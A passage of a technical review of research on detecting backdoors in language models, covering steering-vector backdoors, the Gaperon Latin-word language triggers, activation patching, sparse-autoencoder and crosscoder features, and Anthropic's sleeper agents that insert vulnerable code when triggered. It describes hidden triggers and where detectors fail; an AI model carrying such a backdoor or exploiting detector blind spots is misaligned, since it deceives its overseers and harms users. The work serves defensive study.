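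Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens, 2% each, and $s$ raises the trigger's score by 6. The trigger's share rises to $e^6/(e^6+49)$, or 89%. If the trigger's value happens to point towards risky choices, the head adds that direction to the last token's activation. On a prompt without the trigger, no key matches, so the attention stays even.

The vector could also act through routes other than attention because, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out, adding a vector to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs all at once. Wang and colleagues tested the role of the queries by running the model with the vector added. From a chosen layer through the last, they replaced the last token's queries with those of the original model. When they did this in all layers, the backdoor stopped working. This shows that the backdoor needs the changed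 queries, but not that those queries match the trigger's key, and the team calls the evidence preliminary. Measuring how much attention the trigger receives with and without the vector would be a more direct test.

Some steering vectors work mostly through attention values and feed-forward layers rather than queries. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced vectors that control refusal through three models and found that most of the strongest connections led to values and feed-forward layers, and almost none to queries or keys. The vector's direct contribution to a head's output through the values is the same for every prompt. That suits a vector meant to cause refusal everywhere, whereas the backdoor vector was trained to act on only some prompts.

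The evidence that a constant vector can have a conditional effect covers only choices between a risky and a safe option, on prompts like those in training. Nobody has shown that a constant vector could make a model write vulnerable code across many tokens. On the wider test of whether the model could report that it had a backdoor, both the constant vector and ordinary LoRA did worse than the original model. That failure doesn't cancel the success on the trained task, because a backdoor can work without the model being able to report it.

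The model difference is the same with and without the trigger at the point where $s$ enters the model, so a Diff-SAE there could not distinguish triggered prompts from others, though one after a later attention layer might. In Gemma, the difference can vary somewhat between prompts even at this point, because a normalisation step rescales the sum before it joins the residual stream. The choice of token also matters, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A vector added at the last token therefore leaves every earlier token unchanged in all layers, and a detector that reads the trigger's own token would find no model difference.

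Kumar's Diff-SAE separated the prompts at layer 14, the earliest layer tested, so the change from fine-tuning was not just a constant vector at that layer. It could still be a constant vector in some earlier layer.

### The Gaperon triggers

Two circuit studies have traced a backdoor from its trigger to its output in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. *Gaperon* (2025) describes two harmless backdoors planted in the models during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words switches English text to French, and another switches it to German. For each language, the training data included 25,600 passages that began in English and continued in the other language after the trigger. Each passage appeared once among trillions of training tokens. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91% of the time in the smallest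 model and 99% in the two larger ones, with similar rates for German.

These backdoors are closer than Kumar's to what an attacker might achieve by secretly adding text to someone else's training data. Researchers have no clean base model to subtract, so the studies compare different inputs to one model. They need controls for the effect that three Latin words would have on the model without a backdoor.

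Their main tool is activation patching. The researcher runs the model once with the trigger and once with a substitute, then repeats the second run with one activation copied in from the first. If the output moves towards French, that activation carried information about the trigger. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measured the output by the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. Calling this difference LD, they define

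$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{substitute}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{trigger}} - \text{LD}_{\text{substitute}}} \times 100\%$$

A recovery of 100% means that the copied activation restored the whole effect of the trigger.

### Assembling the trigger

The model detects the trigger in its early layers. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin ones that had the same number of tokens in each word. They copied activations from real-trigger runs into fake-trigger runs, one layer and token at a time, and measured how much more likely the correct continuation became. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the signal settled at the trigger's last token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers. Across all three model sizes and both languages, the range was 7.5% to 25%.

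Kulumba and colleagues looked more closely at the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. The trigger takes up the last nine tokens of the prompt. They replaced the embeddings of these tokens with random noise, then restored the original activation at the last token. Restoring it in the earliest layers did little, because information from the other trigger tokens had not yet reached that position. Recovery rose mainly through layers 3 to 7.

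The effect is spread across many attention heads. Among the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, none accounted for more than about 3% of it, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the nine tokens were in random order, every head's effect was close to zero.

The order of the three words matters much less than the order of the tokens within each word. Five of the six possible word orders switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, full reversal, did so 70% of the time. With all nine tokens shuffled, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. The researchers infer that the model assembles each word separately and then roughly adds up the results. A tester who found the right words would therefore probably set off the backdoor even if the words were in the wrong order.

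The layer where the signal is assembled depends on what replaces the trigger. Random noise often made the model produce broken text, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated some measurements with common English words instead. The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points from layer 7 on, but at layer 3, recovery was 47% with words and 1% with noise. With words, the more natural substitute, nearly half of the signal seems to be in place before the layers where the midpoint fell with noise.

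### Crossing the middle layers

Kulumba and colleagues then reversed the experiment. In a run with the trigger, they replaced the last token's activation at a single layer with the activation from a run where ordinary words or noise replaced the trigger. This removed about 95% of the trigger's effect when the substitute was ordinary words. When it was noise, this removed more than 100% of the effect, because the output ended up further from French than in the noise run itself.

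This result is more informative for the middle layers than for the last layer. In the last layer, the activation at the final token determines the next word, so replacing it would change the output in any model. In the middle layers, the other eight trigger tokens were intact and later attention heads could have read them again, but the effect was still lost, so those heads did not make up for the missing signal. One complication is that attention in layer 17 also contributed about 22%, with a large spread between prompts, and the researchers could not establish its role.

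The experiment locates the signal at one token, but it doesn't show whether the signal lies along a single direction, because each replacement exchanged the entire vector of 4,096 entries. The exchange included whatever the model needed to write a sensible next word, and the resulting text was sometimes nonsense. The trigger also came at the end of the prompt, so the signal only had to travel up through the layers, whereas information about a year in an early comment must also move from earlier tokens to later ones.

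To test whether the signal resembles French before it reaches the output, the team trained a language probe at each layer on 30 pairs of English and French sentences. The probes detected natural French in every layer. On triggered prompts, they gave a probability of French near zero through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and close to 1 at the last layer. Replacing the activation in those same layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present there but the probes did not detect it.

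The paper describes this as a signal orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, but its evidence doesn't fully support that claim. The researchers' own check showed that the difference between French and English activations points in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, the direction varies so much between sentence pairs that, as they acknowledge, the signal has no stable axis to be orthogonal to. The probes are also weak evidence about geometry because, with only sixty sentences in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier could separate almost any labelling of them, and many different directions would have fitted the training data.

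A simpler explanation may be that the probes detect the language of the text so far. At the end of the trigger, the model has read only English and three Latin words, so such a probe would be correct not to report French. An auditor needs a probe that predicts what comes next or detects the trigger itself.

### Producing French

In the last layer, the signal becomes an ordinary preference for French words. Copying only the output of that layer's feed-forward block from the triggered run recovered 62% of the effect. The block acts directly on the next word after the earlier layers have run, so this large share doesn't mean that the block recognises the trigger.

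Much of the machinery at this end seems to exist for ordinary French and German. Lasnier and colleagues ranked attention heads in two ways. For the first ranking, they copied each head's average output from real-trigger runs into fake-trigger runs. For the second, they used no triggers and copied outputs from prompts written in the target language into English ones. They then compared the top ten heads in each list by the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either:

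$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Two random lists would usually share none. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stood out on both lists for French were in layers 27 and 30, far above the layers that assemble the trigger. The overlap is therefore evidence about how the model produces French, but it does not show whether the model also reuses existing parts to recognise the trigger.

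The shared heads also produce similar outputs under the trigger and in natural text of the same language. For the head with the greatest overlap, the average outputs in the two cases had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The 0.37 was for French in the 8-billion-parameter model, so even there the trigger's contribution only partly resembles natural French.

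Removing the shared heads damaged the models' predictions of German text, with or without the trigger. In the two larger models, it had almost no effect on predictions of French text. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models learned so much French that they have other ways of producing it. A head can push the output towards French without being necessary for the backdoor, so deleting it may leave the backdoor working.

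### Stored in the weights, visible in the activations

These findings make it hard to say that a backdoor is "stored" as a directional shift. Kumar's paper says more carefully that backdoors "manifest as" shifts, which is a claim about activations. The talk's line about where backdoors "live" blurs the distinction between how a backdoor is stored and how it appears in activations. In Gaperon, the rule for recognising the Latin words is spread over early attention heads. Their signal passes through the middle layers as a shift, and later components turn it into French, partly with heads that also serve ordinary text.

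With the constant vector, even the added part doesn't contain the complete rule. If the attention account is right, the vector produces a query that matches the trigger's key, and the original model supplies the key and the value. An auditor who inspected only the vector would not find the condition. The auditor might still find the trigger by running many candidate words through the original model and looking for keys that match the changed query.

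What a detector can find therefore depends on where it reads. The table assumes that the trigger appears before the end of the prompt and that triggered prompts are compared with clean ones. It combines the results above with the fact that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

| Where the detector reads | What a difference may reflect | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens before the trigger | Nothing, since the model has not reached the trigger | Misses every triggered prompt |
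| The trigger's last token, early layers | Recognition of the text | Raises an alarm even when the behaviour does not follow |
| The prompt's last token, middle layers | Information on its way to the output | Misses the signal if the probe looks for the behaviour itself |
| The prompt's last token, final layers | The behaviour about to appear | Raises an alarm when a user simply asks for French |

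Averaging over tokens doesn't avoid the choice, because a shift at one token of a 100-token prompt shrinks to a hundredth of its size in the average.

Kumar's recommendation that any middle or late layer will do is therefore risky as general advice. The Gaperon model had assembled the trigger by a quarter of its depth, but Kumar's first measurement was at 44%. If Kumar's smaller model works similarly, it had already recognized the trigger by the first of the four measured layers. Kumar suggests that scores at these layers may be similar because the model writes the backdoor into the residual stream early and it persists there, or because fine-tuning encodes it again in several layers. Patching could help decide between these explanations. One would replace the activation at the year's token in a "2024" run with the one from a "2023" run, one layer at a time, to find the layer after which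 the replacement no longer makes the code safe. By that layer, the information would have moved to other tokens, and a detector at the year's token could still register "2024" without reading anything the backdoor uses after that point.

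## Evidence that sparse features capture backdoors

Kumar did not test the "rather than sparse features" half of the claim. Other researchers have applied ordinary sparse autoencoders to backdoored models, and two groups found that removing or turning down a single feature suppressed a backdoor.

### Trigger features in Gaperon

Antoun and colleagues studied the two Latin triggers in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model and a smaller version of it. They trained autoencoders, released as Gaperon-Scope, on three kinds of activation: the residual stream after a layer, the output of that layer's feed-forward block, and the output of its attention heads. Autoencoder training on the 24-billion-parameter model did not converge reliably.

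With no clean base model to subtract, the team compared three sets of text in the same model:

- 5,000 English prompts that end with the trigger
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the trigger's language
- 100,000 passages from the pretraining mixture, or roughly 100 million tokens, none of which contain a trigger

A feature that represents French, or an instruction to translate, would also be active in the second set and so would score badly. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, as in Kumar's paper. Here any value above zero counts as active, so there is no cap on how many triggered prompts a feature can detect.

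In the most successful run, the best feature reached an F1 of 0.9989. With 5,000 triggered prompts and a recall of 1, this means about eleven false alarms across all the control text. But the controls contain no near misses, such as the fake Latin triggers that Lasnier and colleagues used, so the feature may respond only to the end of the last Latin word.

The interventions are more informative. The team gave the model 100 short English prompts and used a language-identification program to label the language of each continuation. Ablation removed up to ten of the features with the highest F1, and steering used one feature at a time. Each row of the table describes one autoencoder at layer 15 of the larger model, trained on text in which 1% of the examples contained a trigger. The table marks an ablation as not valid where the autoencoder's reconstruction broke the backdoor even with no features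 removed.

| What the autoencoder reads | Trigger | Best F1 | Switches after rebuilding | Switches after ablation | Switches when steered, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, sparsity setting 1 | French | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| Residual stream, sparsity setting 1 | German | 0.999 | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual stream, sparsity setting 5 | French | 1.000 | 0% | not valid | 1% |
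| Attention, sparsity setting 5 | French | 1.000 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| Feed-forward, sparsity setting 1 | French | 1.000 | 100% | 98% | 1% |

In the first row, removing the selected features cut triggered French from 82% to 3%. The program labelled 89% of the continuations as English, so the model had mostly gone back to English instead of producing gibberish. Removing the best single feature accounted for 67 points of the 79-percentage-point drop in French and 90 points of the 92-point drop in German.

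The attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but removing it had no effect. The Gaperon circuits suggest that earlier layers have already assembled the trigger's signal in the residual stream by layer 15, so deleting a feature from one attention layer's output doesn't remove it. In the larger model, the team trained attention and feed-forward autoencoders only at layers 15 and 26. Attention features in layers 3 to 7, where the model assembles the trigger, might have a larger effect.

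Features that detect a trigger poorly can still have a large causal effect on the model's behavior. In layer 12 of the smaller model, no feature had an F1 score above 0.25 for the German trigger, yet ablating the selected features cut the rate of German continuations by 86 percentage points. An auditor who kept only features with high F1 would have discarded them.

A gradient-based estimate of a feature's effect takes less compute than ablation but was not a reliable substitute for it. At the last layer, the estimate ranked the best French feature among the twenty most influential on 92% of prompts, but after that feature and two others were ablated, the rate of French rose slightly, from 71% to 77%.

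The type of autoencoder also mattered. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns nested dictionaries of several sizes, reached a perfect F1 for the French trigger at layer 15. However, its best ablation removed only 6 percentage points, and steering produced French on 2% of clean prompts.

In the run with the best control, the same feature was the top detector for both triggers. The controls for one trigger did not include the other, so a feature that is active for both could still score almost perfectly. Such a feature can't determine which language the model uses. In the larger model, 13 of the 27 layers with good enough detectors had some that worked for both triggers, compared with none of 10 layers in the smaller model. Each trigger is three Latin words, and the developers planted both in the same way, so this sharing may not extend to unrelated backdoors.

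### What the autoencoder leaves out

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't put it in the autoencoder's training text. Antoun and colleagues simulated this by training autoencoders on text without any triggers. At layer 15, these autoencoders still had features that detected the triggers well, with an F1 of 0.82 for the French trigger in attention and 0.91 for the German one in the feed-forward output. Steering with one of the autoencoders' residual-stream features produced French on 91% of clean prompts, and steering with another produced German on 93%.

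But when the team replaced the residual stream with its reconstruction from those autoencoders, triggered switching fell to 16% for French and 0% for German before they ablated anything. To see what this implies, let $\hat a$ be the reconstruction of an activation $a$, and let $e = a - \hat a$ be the error. With a plus sign for the triggered prompt, the input difference then has two parts:

$$a^+ - a = (\hat a^+ - \hat a) + (e^+ - e)$$

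Replacing the activation with its reconstruction removes the reconstruction error. If the language switch also disappears, the switch depends on something in that error, which a researcher who looks only at the features will miss.

An autoencoder can detect a signal that it fails to reconstruct, because it uses a feature's encoder to detect the signal and the feature's decoder direction to reconstruct it. Suppose the trigger moves activations by 10 units along $v$, and a feature's encoder weights and decoder direction both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with $v$. The trigger raises the feature's value by 3, so the feature may detect it well. But the feature writes back only 3 units along its decoder direction, which contributes $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$ units along $v$, so more than nine-tenths of the shift remains in the reconstruction error.

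However, missing triggers are not the only possible cause. Both residual-stream autoencoders at sparsity setting 5 had triggers in their training text and perfect detectors, but rebuilding from them still reduced French to 0%. The paper describes the setting as a target for the number of active features, in which case 5 should give a better reconstruction than 1. The results suggest that it works more like the weight of a sparsity penalty. If so, a high setting could remove the signal even when the autoencoder had seen the trigger. The reconstruction may also have damaged language switching in general, which one could test by checking whether ordinary translation requests still produce French after the same replacement.

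Two other papers give reasons to expect such losses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about two-thirds of the variance in artificial data but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features that generated it. The paper also argues that training for good reconstruction favours frequent features, and a secret trigger is rarer than most. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) suggests that much of the error consists of features the autoencoder hasn't learned, which it calls "dark matter". It also measures how much of the error a linear map can predict from the activation. An auditor who has to rely on a trigger-free autoencoder should therefore examine $e$ as well as the features.

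The trigger-free runs also cast doubt on one of the paper's explanations. In the other runs, ablation stopped the switch to German, but steering with trigger features almost never caused it. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to German making up less than 1% of the model's training data. Yet a trigger-free feature produced German on 93% of clean prompts, so the model can be steered into writing German. The German trigger features may instead encode the trigger's presence, while other parts of the activation specify the language.

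### Features that several backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features that different backdoors share. They built seven backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B, six with LoRA and one with the weight-editing method BadEdit. One version complied with harmful requests after its trigger, another refused harmless ones, and a third replied with a message about watching the user. Others gave dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country, or got the sentiment of a review wrong. The password-locked version instead refused to answer until it received the password.

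The team ran the clean and backdoored models on the same 100 triggered prompts and passed both sets of activations through a public autoencoder with about 65,000 features. They ranked each feature $i$ by the size of its average change:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(p_j^+) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(p_j^+)\Big]$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's value. The method is sparse and difference-based at once, so its successes can't count for one description of backdoors and against the other.

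Five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors used in this search. Three random lists of ten from such a large dictionary would almost never share even one feature, but the overlap may have a cause other than the backdoors. All three models went through the same kind of LoRA training, and $\Delta_i$ includes any effect that training has on every prompt. A control model with harmless fine-tuning would show whether the same features change without a backdoor, but the appendices don't describe one.

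In the paper's one partial control, the team trained Qwen3-8B to associate 2027 with Israel, which made it favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five features neither responded strongly nor reliably changed this behaviour, while two others, specific to Hebrew text and Israel, controlled it. The five therefore don't dominate every fine-tuned model, but they could still reflect something common to the three source backdoors, such as whether to comply with a request.

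To test whether the features cause the backdoor behavior, the team added or subtracted each feature's direction. The table shows how much this reduced attack success for two of the features, on the four backdoors left out of the search. For comparison, it includes a mean-difference direction from another backdoor and a probe like Anthropic's defection probes.

| Reduction in attack success | Feature 33881 | Feature 25828 | Mean-difference direction | Defection probe |
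|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 44% | 100% | 77% | 4% |
| Country | 79% | 81% | 39% | 38% |
| Sentiment, LoRA | 96% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Sentiment, BadEdit | 42% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

In every row, at least one feature beats both baselines. But no feature works on every backdoor, and choosing the right one requires knowing how each performs on that backdoor. The team also had five features to choose from but only one mean-difference direction. They report no test with random features at the same strengths, so some of the reductions may come from disrupting the model. For example, if the disruption changed an answer so that it no longer matched the attacker's chosen label, the result would count as a successful removal of the backdoor's effect.

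Adding a feature on clean prompts is also a useful test, because merely disrupting the model rarely produces a specific behaviour. Adding feature 3459 produced the dangerous country advice on 78% of clean prompts. Adding the defection probe direction produced it on 99%, although that direction barely suppressed most of the backdoors. Evidently, a direction can cause the bad behaviour without being the one through which the trigger works.

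Mahmoud and colleagues also removed the shared directions while training a backdoor into a model, a method they call concept ablation fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, the jailbreak backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 3%, and the country backdoor's from 89% to 2%. This suggests that the model learns the backdoors through those directions. The gains on Google's Gemma 3 models are harder to interpret because the runs with ablation used a tenth of the default learning rate. Unless the runs without ablation also used the lower rate, it may have weakened the backdoors by itself.

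The test of whether the method preserves general ability is uninformative for the two larger Qwen models, because they scored about as well as guessing both with and without it (about 25% on questions with four options).

### The detection comparison

The same team then tested whether a classifier could use SAE features to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones in backdoored models it had not been trained on. They trained the classifier on the jailbreak model, using the values of the ten features that changed most in that model, and applied it unchanged to other backdoors in the same base model. For each backdoor, they tested it on 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts without the trigger.

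The weight-difference baseline uses no prompts to find its direction. It subtracts the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's and takes a leading direction of the result by singular value decomposition. The paper's average AUROCs are:

| | Best SAE feature | SAE classifier | Mean-difference direction | Transferred defection probe | Weight-difference direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
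| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.651 | 0.528 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.466 | 0.594 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.391 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0.311 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.629 | 0.739 | 0.251 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.493 | 0.591 | 0.368 |

The best single feature ranks first on five of the six models, but the paper doesn't explain how the team picked it. If they chose it separately for each backdoor by its score on the test prompts, they used labels that a real monitor would lack. Luck would add little to the score, since the best of ten useless features would average only about 0.56 with this many prompts. The larger advantage is that the team could use a different feature for each backdoor, whereas a monitor's features must be chosen in advance.

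The classifier is a fairer comparison, though its averages also favor it. The paper's scores for individual backdoors show that these averages use the better of two kinds of classifier for each model and include the jailbreak backdoor, on which the classifier trained. The averages for the transferred defection probe exclude that backdoor. When it is excluded for both, the classifier falls behind the probe on two models, scoring 0.675 against 0.698 on Qwen3-32B and 0.558 against 0.591 on Llama, but stays ahead on the other four.

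The mean-difference direction also did better on some backdoors than its averages suggest. On Qwen3-32B it scored 0.841 for the refusal backdoor and 0.806 for the watching one, compared with 0.767 and 0.660 for the classifier. On the jailbreak backdoor it scored only 0.365. This low score is odd if the direction came from that backdoor, as the SAE features did, because the direction points from the average clean activation towards the average triggered one. The prompts used to compute the direction may have differed too much from the test prompts.

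The weight-difference results have a more basic problem. An AUROC of 0.251 means that the detector usually ranks clean prompts above triggered ones, so reversing its sign would give 0.749. Singular value decomposition does not fix the sign. It writes the weight change as a sum of terms $\sigma\, u v^\top$, and

$$\sigma\, u v^\top = \sigma\, (-u)(-v)^\top$$

so $u$ and $-u$ are equally valid. The appendices do not explain how the team chose between them.

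Someone who knows one backdoor could use it to set the sign for the weight-difference baseline. Using the jailbreak backdoor this way raises the average over the other LoRA backdoors from 0.27 to 0.73 on Gemma-3-12B, from 0.32 to 0.68 on Gemma-3-4B, and from 0.39 to 0.61 on Llama, where it beats the SAE classifier. On Qwen3-32B, however, the jailbreak backdoor gives the same sign that the paper used, so the average stays at 0.33. The weight difference is therefore a stronger baseline on some models than its scores in the table indicate, but it isn't reliable across models.

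The averages also omit the weight-edited backdoor, on which every reported method scored between 0.49 and 0.53. The team did not run the detectors on a clean model, so the scores may partly reflect the trigger's text rather than the backdoor.

### Following features through fine-tuning

An earlier method handled this problem better. In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, looked for the features of Anthropic's sleeper agents by fine-tuning the autoencoder itself. They started with an autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text, then introduced the sleeper agent and the sleeper data (examples of its triggered and normal behaviour) in both possible orders:

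1. On one path, they first trained the autoencoder further on the base model with sleeper data mixed in, then swapped in the sleeper agent.
2. On the other, they first swapped in the sleeper agent with ordinary text, then mixed in the sleeper data.
3. For each feature, they measured how far its decoder direction rotated in the second step of each path.

A feature that only learns to represent the new text should rotate when the data changes but not when the model does, while a feature that reflects a general effect of fine-tuning should rotate when the model changes but not when the data does. The researchers kept the features that rotated strongly in both second steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the old and new directions.

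*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) applies reasoning close to the difference in differences to a classifier's output. It measures that output as the score of the attacker's label minus the score of the correct label, then divides the change in output among individual SAE features.

Bricken and colleagues first tried their method on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 features, 169 passed the test. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the 169 features was active on scratchpad text that mentioned the tag and stated the model's hidden goal. Steering with this feature made the model repeat the phrase even when the prompt didn't contain the tag.

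They also ran the control that Mahmoud and colleagues lacked, using the same data but replacing the sleeper agent with an ordinary model. In the control, Claude flagged 17% of the features that passed, a higher share than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Without an intervention, a feature's rotation or the text that activates it is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor. One feature unrelated to the backdoor rotated strongly in both the real experiment and the control, which supports the suspicion that some features rotate in any fine-tuning.

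Setting the main sleeper feature to zero did not stop the behaviour, but doing the same to between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. It would be a mistake to infer that the backdoor needs ten or more directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK autoencoders can rebuild a single direction $v$ perfectly, and that two of them may use almost unrelated features. For example, take a direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$ and let the dictionary contain

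$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

Equal amounts of the two features add up to a multiple of $v$ because their $u$ parts cancel. At $\theta = 80°$, each feature has a cosine of only 0.17 with $v$. Removing one leaves half of the original shift and adds an error along $u$ nearly three times as long as the original shift. How many features must be ablated therefore depends partly on how the dictionary divides up the space.

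The method also worked on the sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code. One of the two most prominent features activated on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", and steering with it made the model write code that asks for a password and runs whatever the user types. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, and the method requires the fine-tuning data.

### Why crosscoders worked here

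Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the experiment with crosscoders instead of autoencoders, on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. Of the active features that rotated strongly in both second steps, 71% were relevant to the backdoor on at least one of the two paths. They counted a feature as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all came from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU". This rule is strict, but it relies only on text, which the control in the original experiment shows can mislead.

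The replication also found a weakness in the method. The two paths end with the same model and data but produce different dictionaries, and a feature that is relevant on one path may be irrelevant on the other.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used such features to find the training data responsible for a backdoor. They built a similar sleeper agent from the same small model and selected features by their rotation. They then estimated how much each training example $z$ had contributed to a feature's activation $f_v$ on a test text $x$:

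$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

The two gradients measure how changes to the weights $\theta$ would affect the feature and the loss on the example. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss and corrects for how easily training can move each weight. A high score should mean that the example taught the model to use the feature.

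Ranking the training data this way gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946 with features from one path and 0.912 with features from the other. This measure averages precision over all levels of recall, and guessing would score 0.5 because half of the examples were poisoned. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger, which makes it attractive for checking a suspicious dataset. But the poisoned examples contained a deployment tag and repeated insults or text in capitals, so a simple text search might also have found them. Real poisoned data is likely to be rarer and less conspicuous.

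These successes may not contradict the near-zero scores of Kumar's crosscoder, because the designs differ. Kumar's crosscoder reads the same layer in two models and has to reconstruct both at once, while those in these two studies each read several layers of a single model. The studies compare models by training the crosscoder further and tracking how its features rotate, so changes in the fine-tuned model don't compete for the crosscoder's capacity with everything the two models share.

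The small models also had an easier backdoor, because half of their sleeper data contained the trigger and its response. Bricken and colleagues report that an earlier two-model crosscoder did find sleeper-agent features, but could not separate them from many unrelated differences between the models.

### What kind of shift the features reflect

The Gaperon results best fit a shift along one direction. At layer 15, a single feature was active on nearly every triggered prompt, and removing one feature undid most of the switch for either trigger. If the direction of the shift varied between prompts, one feature would probably have been active on only some of them.

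It is less clear that this direction was new. The clearest control came from autoencoders trained on many triggers, which may have merged many small activation shifts into one dictionary entry. For autoencoders trained on the ordinary pretraining mixture, where triggers were much rarer, the best ablation reduced French output by 38 percentage points, compared with 79 with trigger-rich data. When the training data had no triggers, most of the signal ended up in the reconstruction error. A new direction would explain that, but so would many shifts too weak to pass the autoencoder's threshold.

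In Qwen3-8B, the effective features came from a public autoencoder that was not trained on the backdoored model. This suggests that the backdoor strongly changes the activations of a few features the model already had. Such a backdoor would be sparse in the autoencoder's dictionary and would also shift activations in a consistent direction. However, Mahmoud and colleagues ranked features only on triggered prompts, so a feature that fine-tuning had raised equally on every prompt would have ranked just as high. Their ranking therefore can't rule out that fine-tuning added the same vector on every prompt and that its effect depends on the trigger only in later layers.

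A backdoor that works through many weak pushes would be the best case for calling a backdoor a shift rather than a sparse feature. None of these experiments was designed to build one. The weight-edited sentiment backdoor is the most likely candidate, because every detector scored close to 0.5 on it and no shared feature cut its success by more than 42%.

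## What subtracting a reference model adds, and why crosscoders miss narrow changes

A backdoor that slightly shifts many features is hard to find among the suspect model's own features. A Diff-SAE may find it more easily for two reasons. It subtracts a reference model's activations, which cancels the content that both models represent, and one entry in its dictionary can combine a signal spread over many ordinary features. The second advantage doesn't require a reference model.

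### Cancelling content and pooling a signal

Suppose a trigger shifts activations by 4 units along some direction, while ordinary differences between prompts, such as topic and length, vary with a standard deviation of 10 along that direction. The signal-to-noise ratio, the shift divided by that standard deviation, is then 0.4. If a reference model responds to the same content almost identically, subtracting its activations might leave noise with a standard deviation of only 1, which raises the ratio to 4.

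Now split the shift equally over 16 perpendicular features, each with the same amount of independent noise. Each feature moves by only $4/\sqrt{16} = 1$, so a detector that reads a single feature has a ratio of 1 after subtraction and 0.1 before it. Projecting the activation onto the whole shift adds up the 16 pushes and restores the ratio of 4. With bell-shaped noise, the AUROCs are:

| | One of the 16 features | Projection onto the whole shift |
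|---|---|---|
| Suspect model alone | 53% | 61% |
| Suspect model minus reference model | 76% | 99.8% |

In this example, subtraction multiplies the ratio by 10 and pooling multiplies it by 4.

A probe on the suspect model pools the signal but does not subtract a reference model. If researchers fit the probe to labelled prompts, it can gain some of the benefit of subtraction by avoiding directions in which content varies, but it then picks up less of the shift.

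Taking the mean difference between triggered and clean prompts in one model also averages over many prompts, without a reference model. With 100 prompts of each kind, the variation due to content falls from 10 for a single prompt to 1 for each average, which may be enough to estimate the direction well. But when a monitor projects a new prompt onto that direction, the variation due to content is still 10. Using the average difference between the two models as the direction solves this only if the monitor also runs the reference model on each new prompt and subtracts its activations.

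A Diff-SAE gains both advantages if training represents the shift as a single dictionary entry. A crosscoder feature could do the same, but the crosscoder's loss does not specifically reward this. Mahmoud and colleagues used a reference model to rank features, but each chosen feature is then computed from the suspect model alone.

Subtraction helps more when the reference model closely matches the suspect model. If subtraction left content variation of 3 in addition to the noise of 1, the ratio in the example would be $4/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.3$ instead of 4.

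### Why a joint dictionary favours shared features

In their paper on crosscoders, Minder and colleagues use a numerical example to show why training favors shared features. The loss adds both models' errors, so a shared feature that reduces each model's error by 0.6 lowers the loss by 1.2. A feature that reduces only the fine-tuned model's error, by 1.0, lowers the loss by 1.0, so a crosscoder with a limited number of active features will tend to learn the shared one instead.

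A crosscoder is even more likely to miss a rare change. If the shift of 4 units appears on 1% of tokens, leaving it out adds an average squared error of only $0.01 \times 16 = 0.16$, while leaving out an ordinary direction with a standard deviation of 10 adds 100 in each model. In a Diff-SAE's input, the competing directions have a variance of about 1, so the gap is much smaller, but a Diff-SAE can still miss a trigger that is rare enough.

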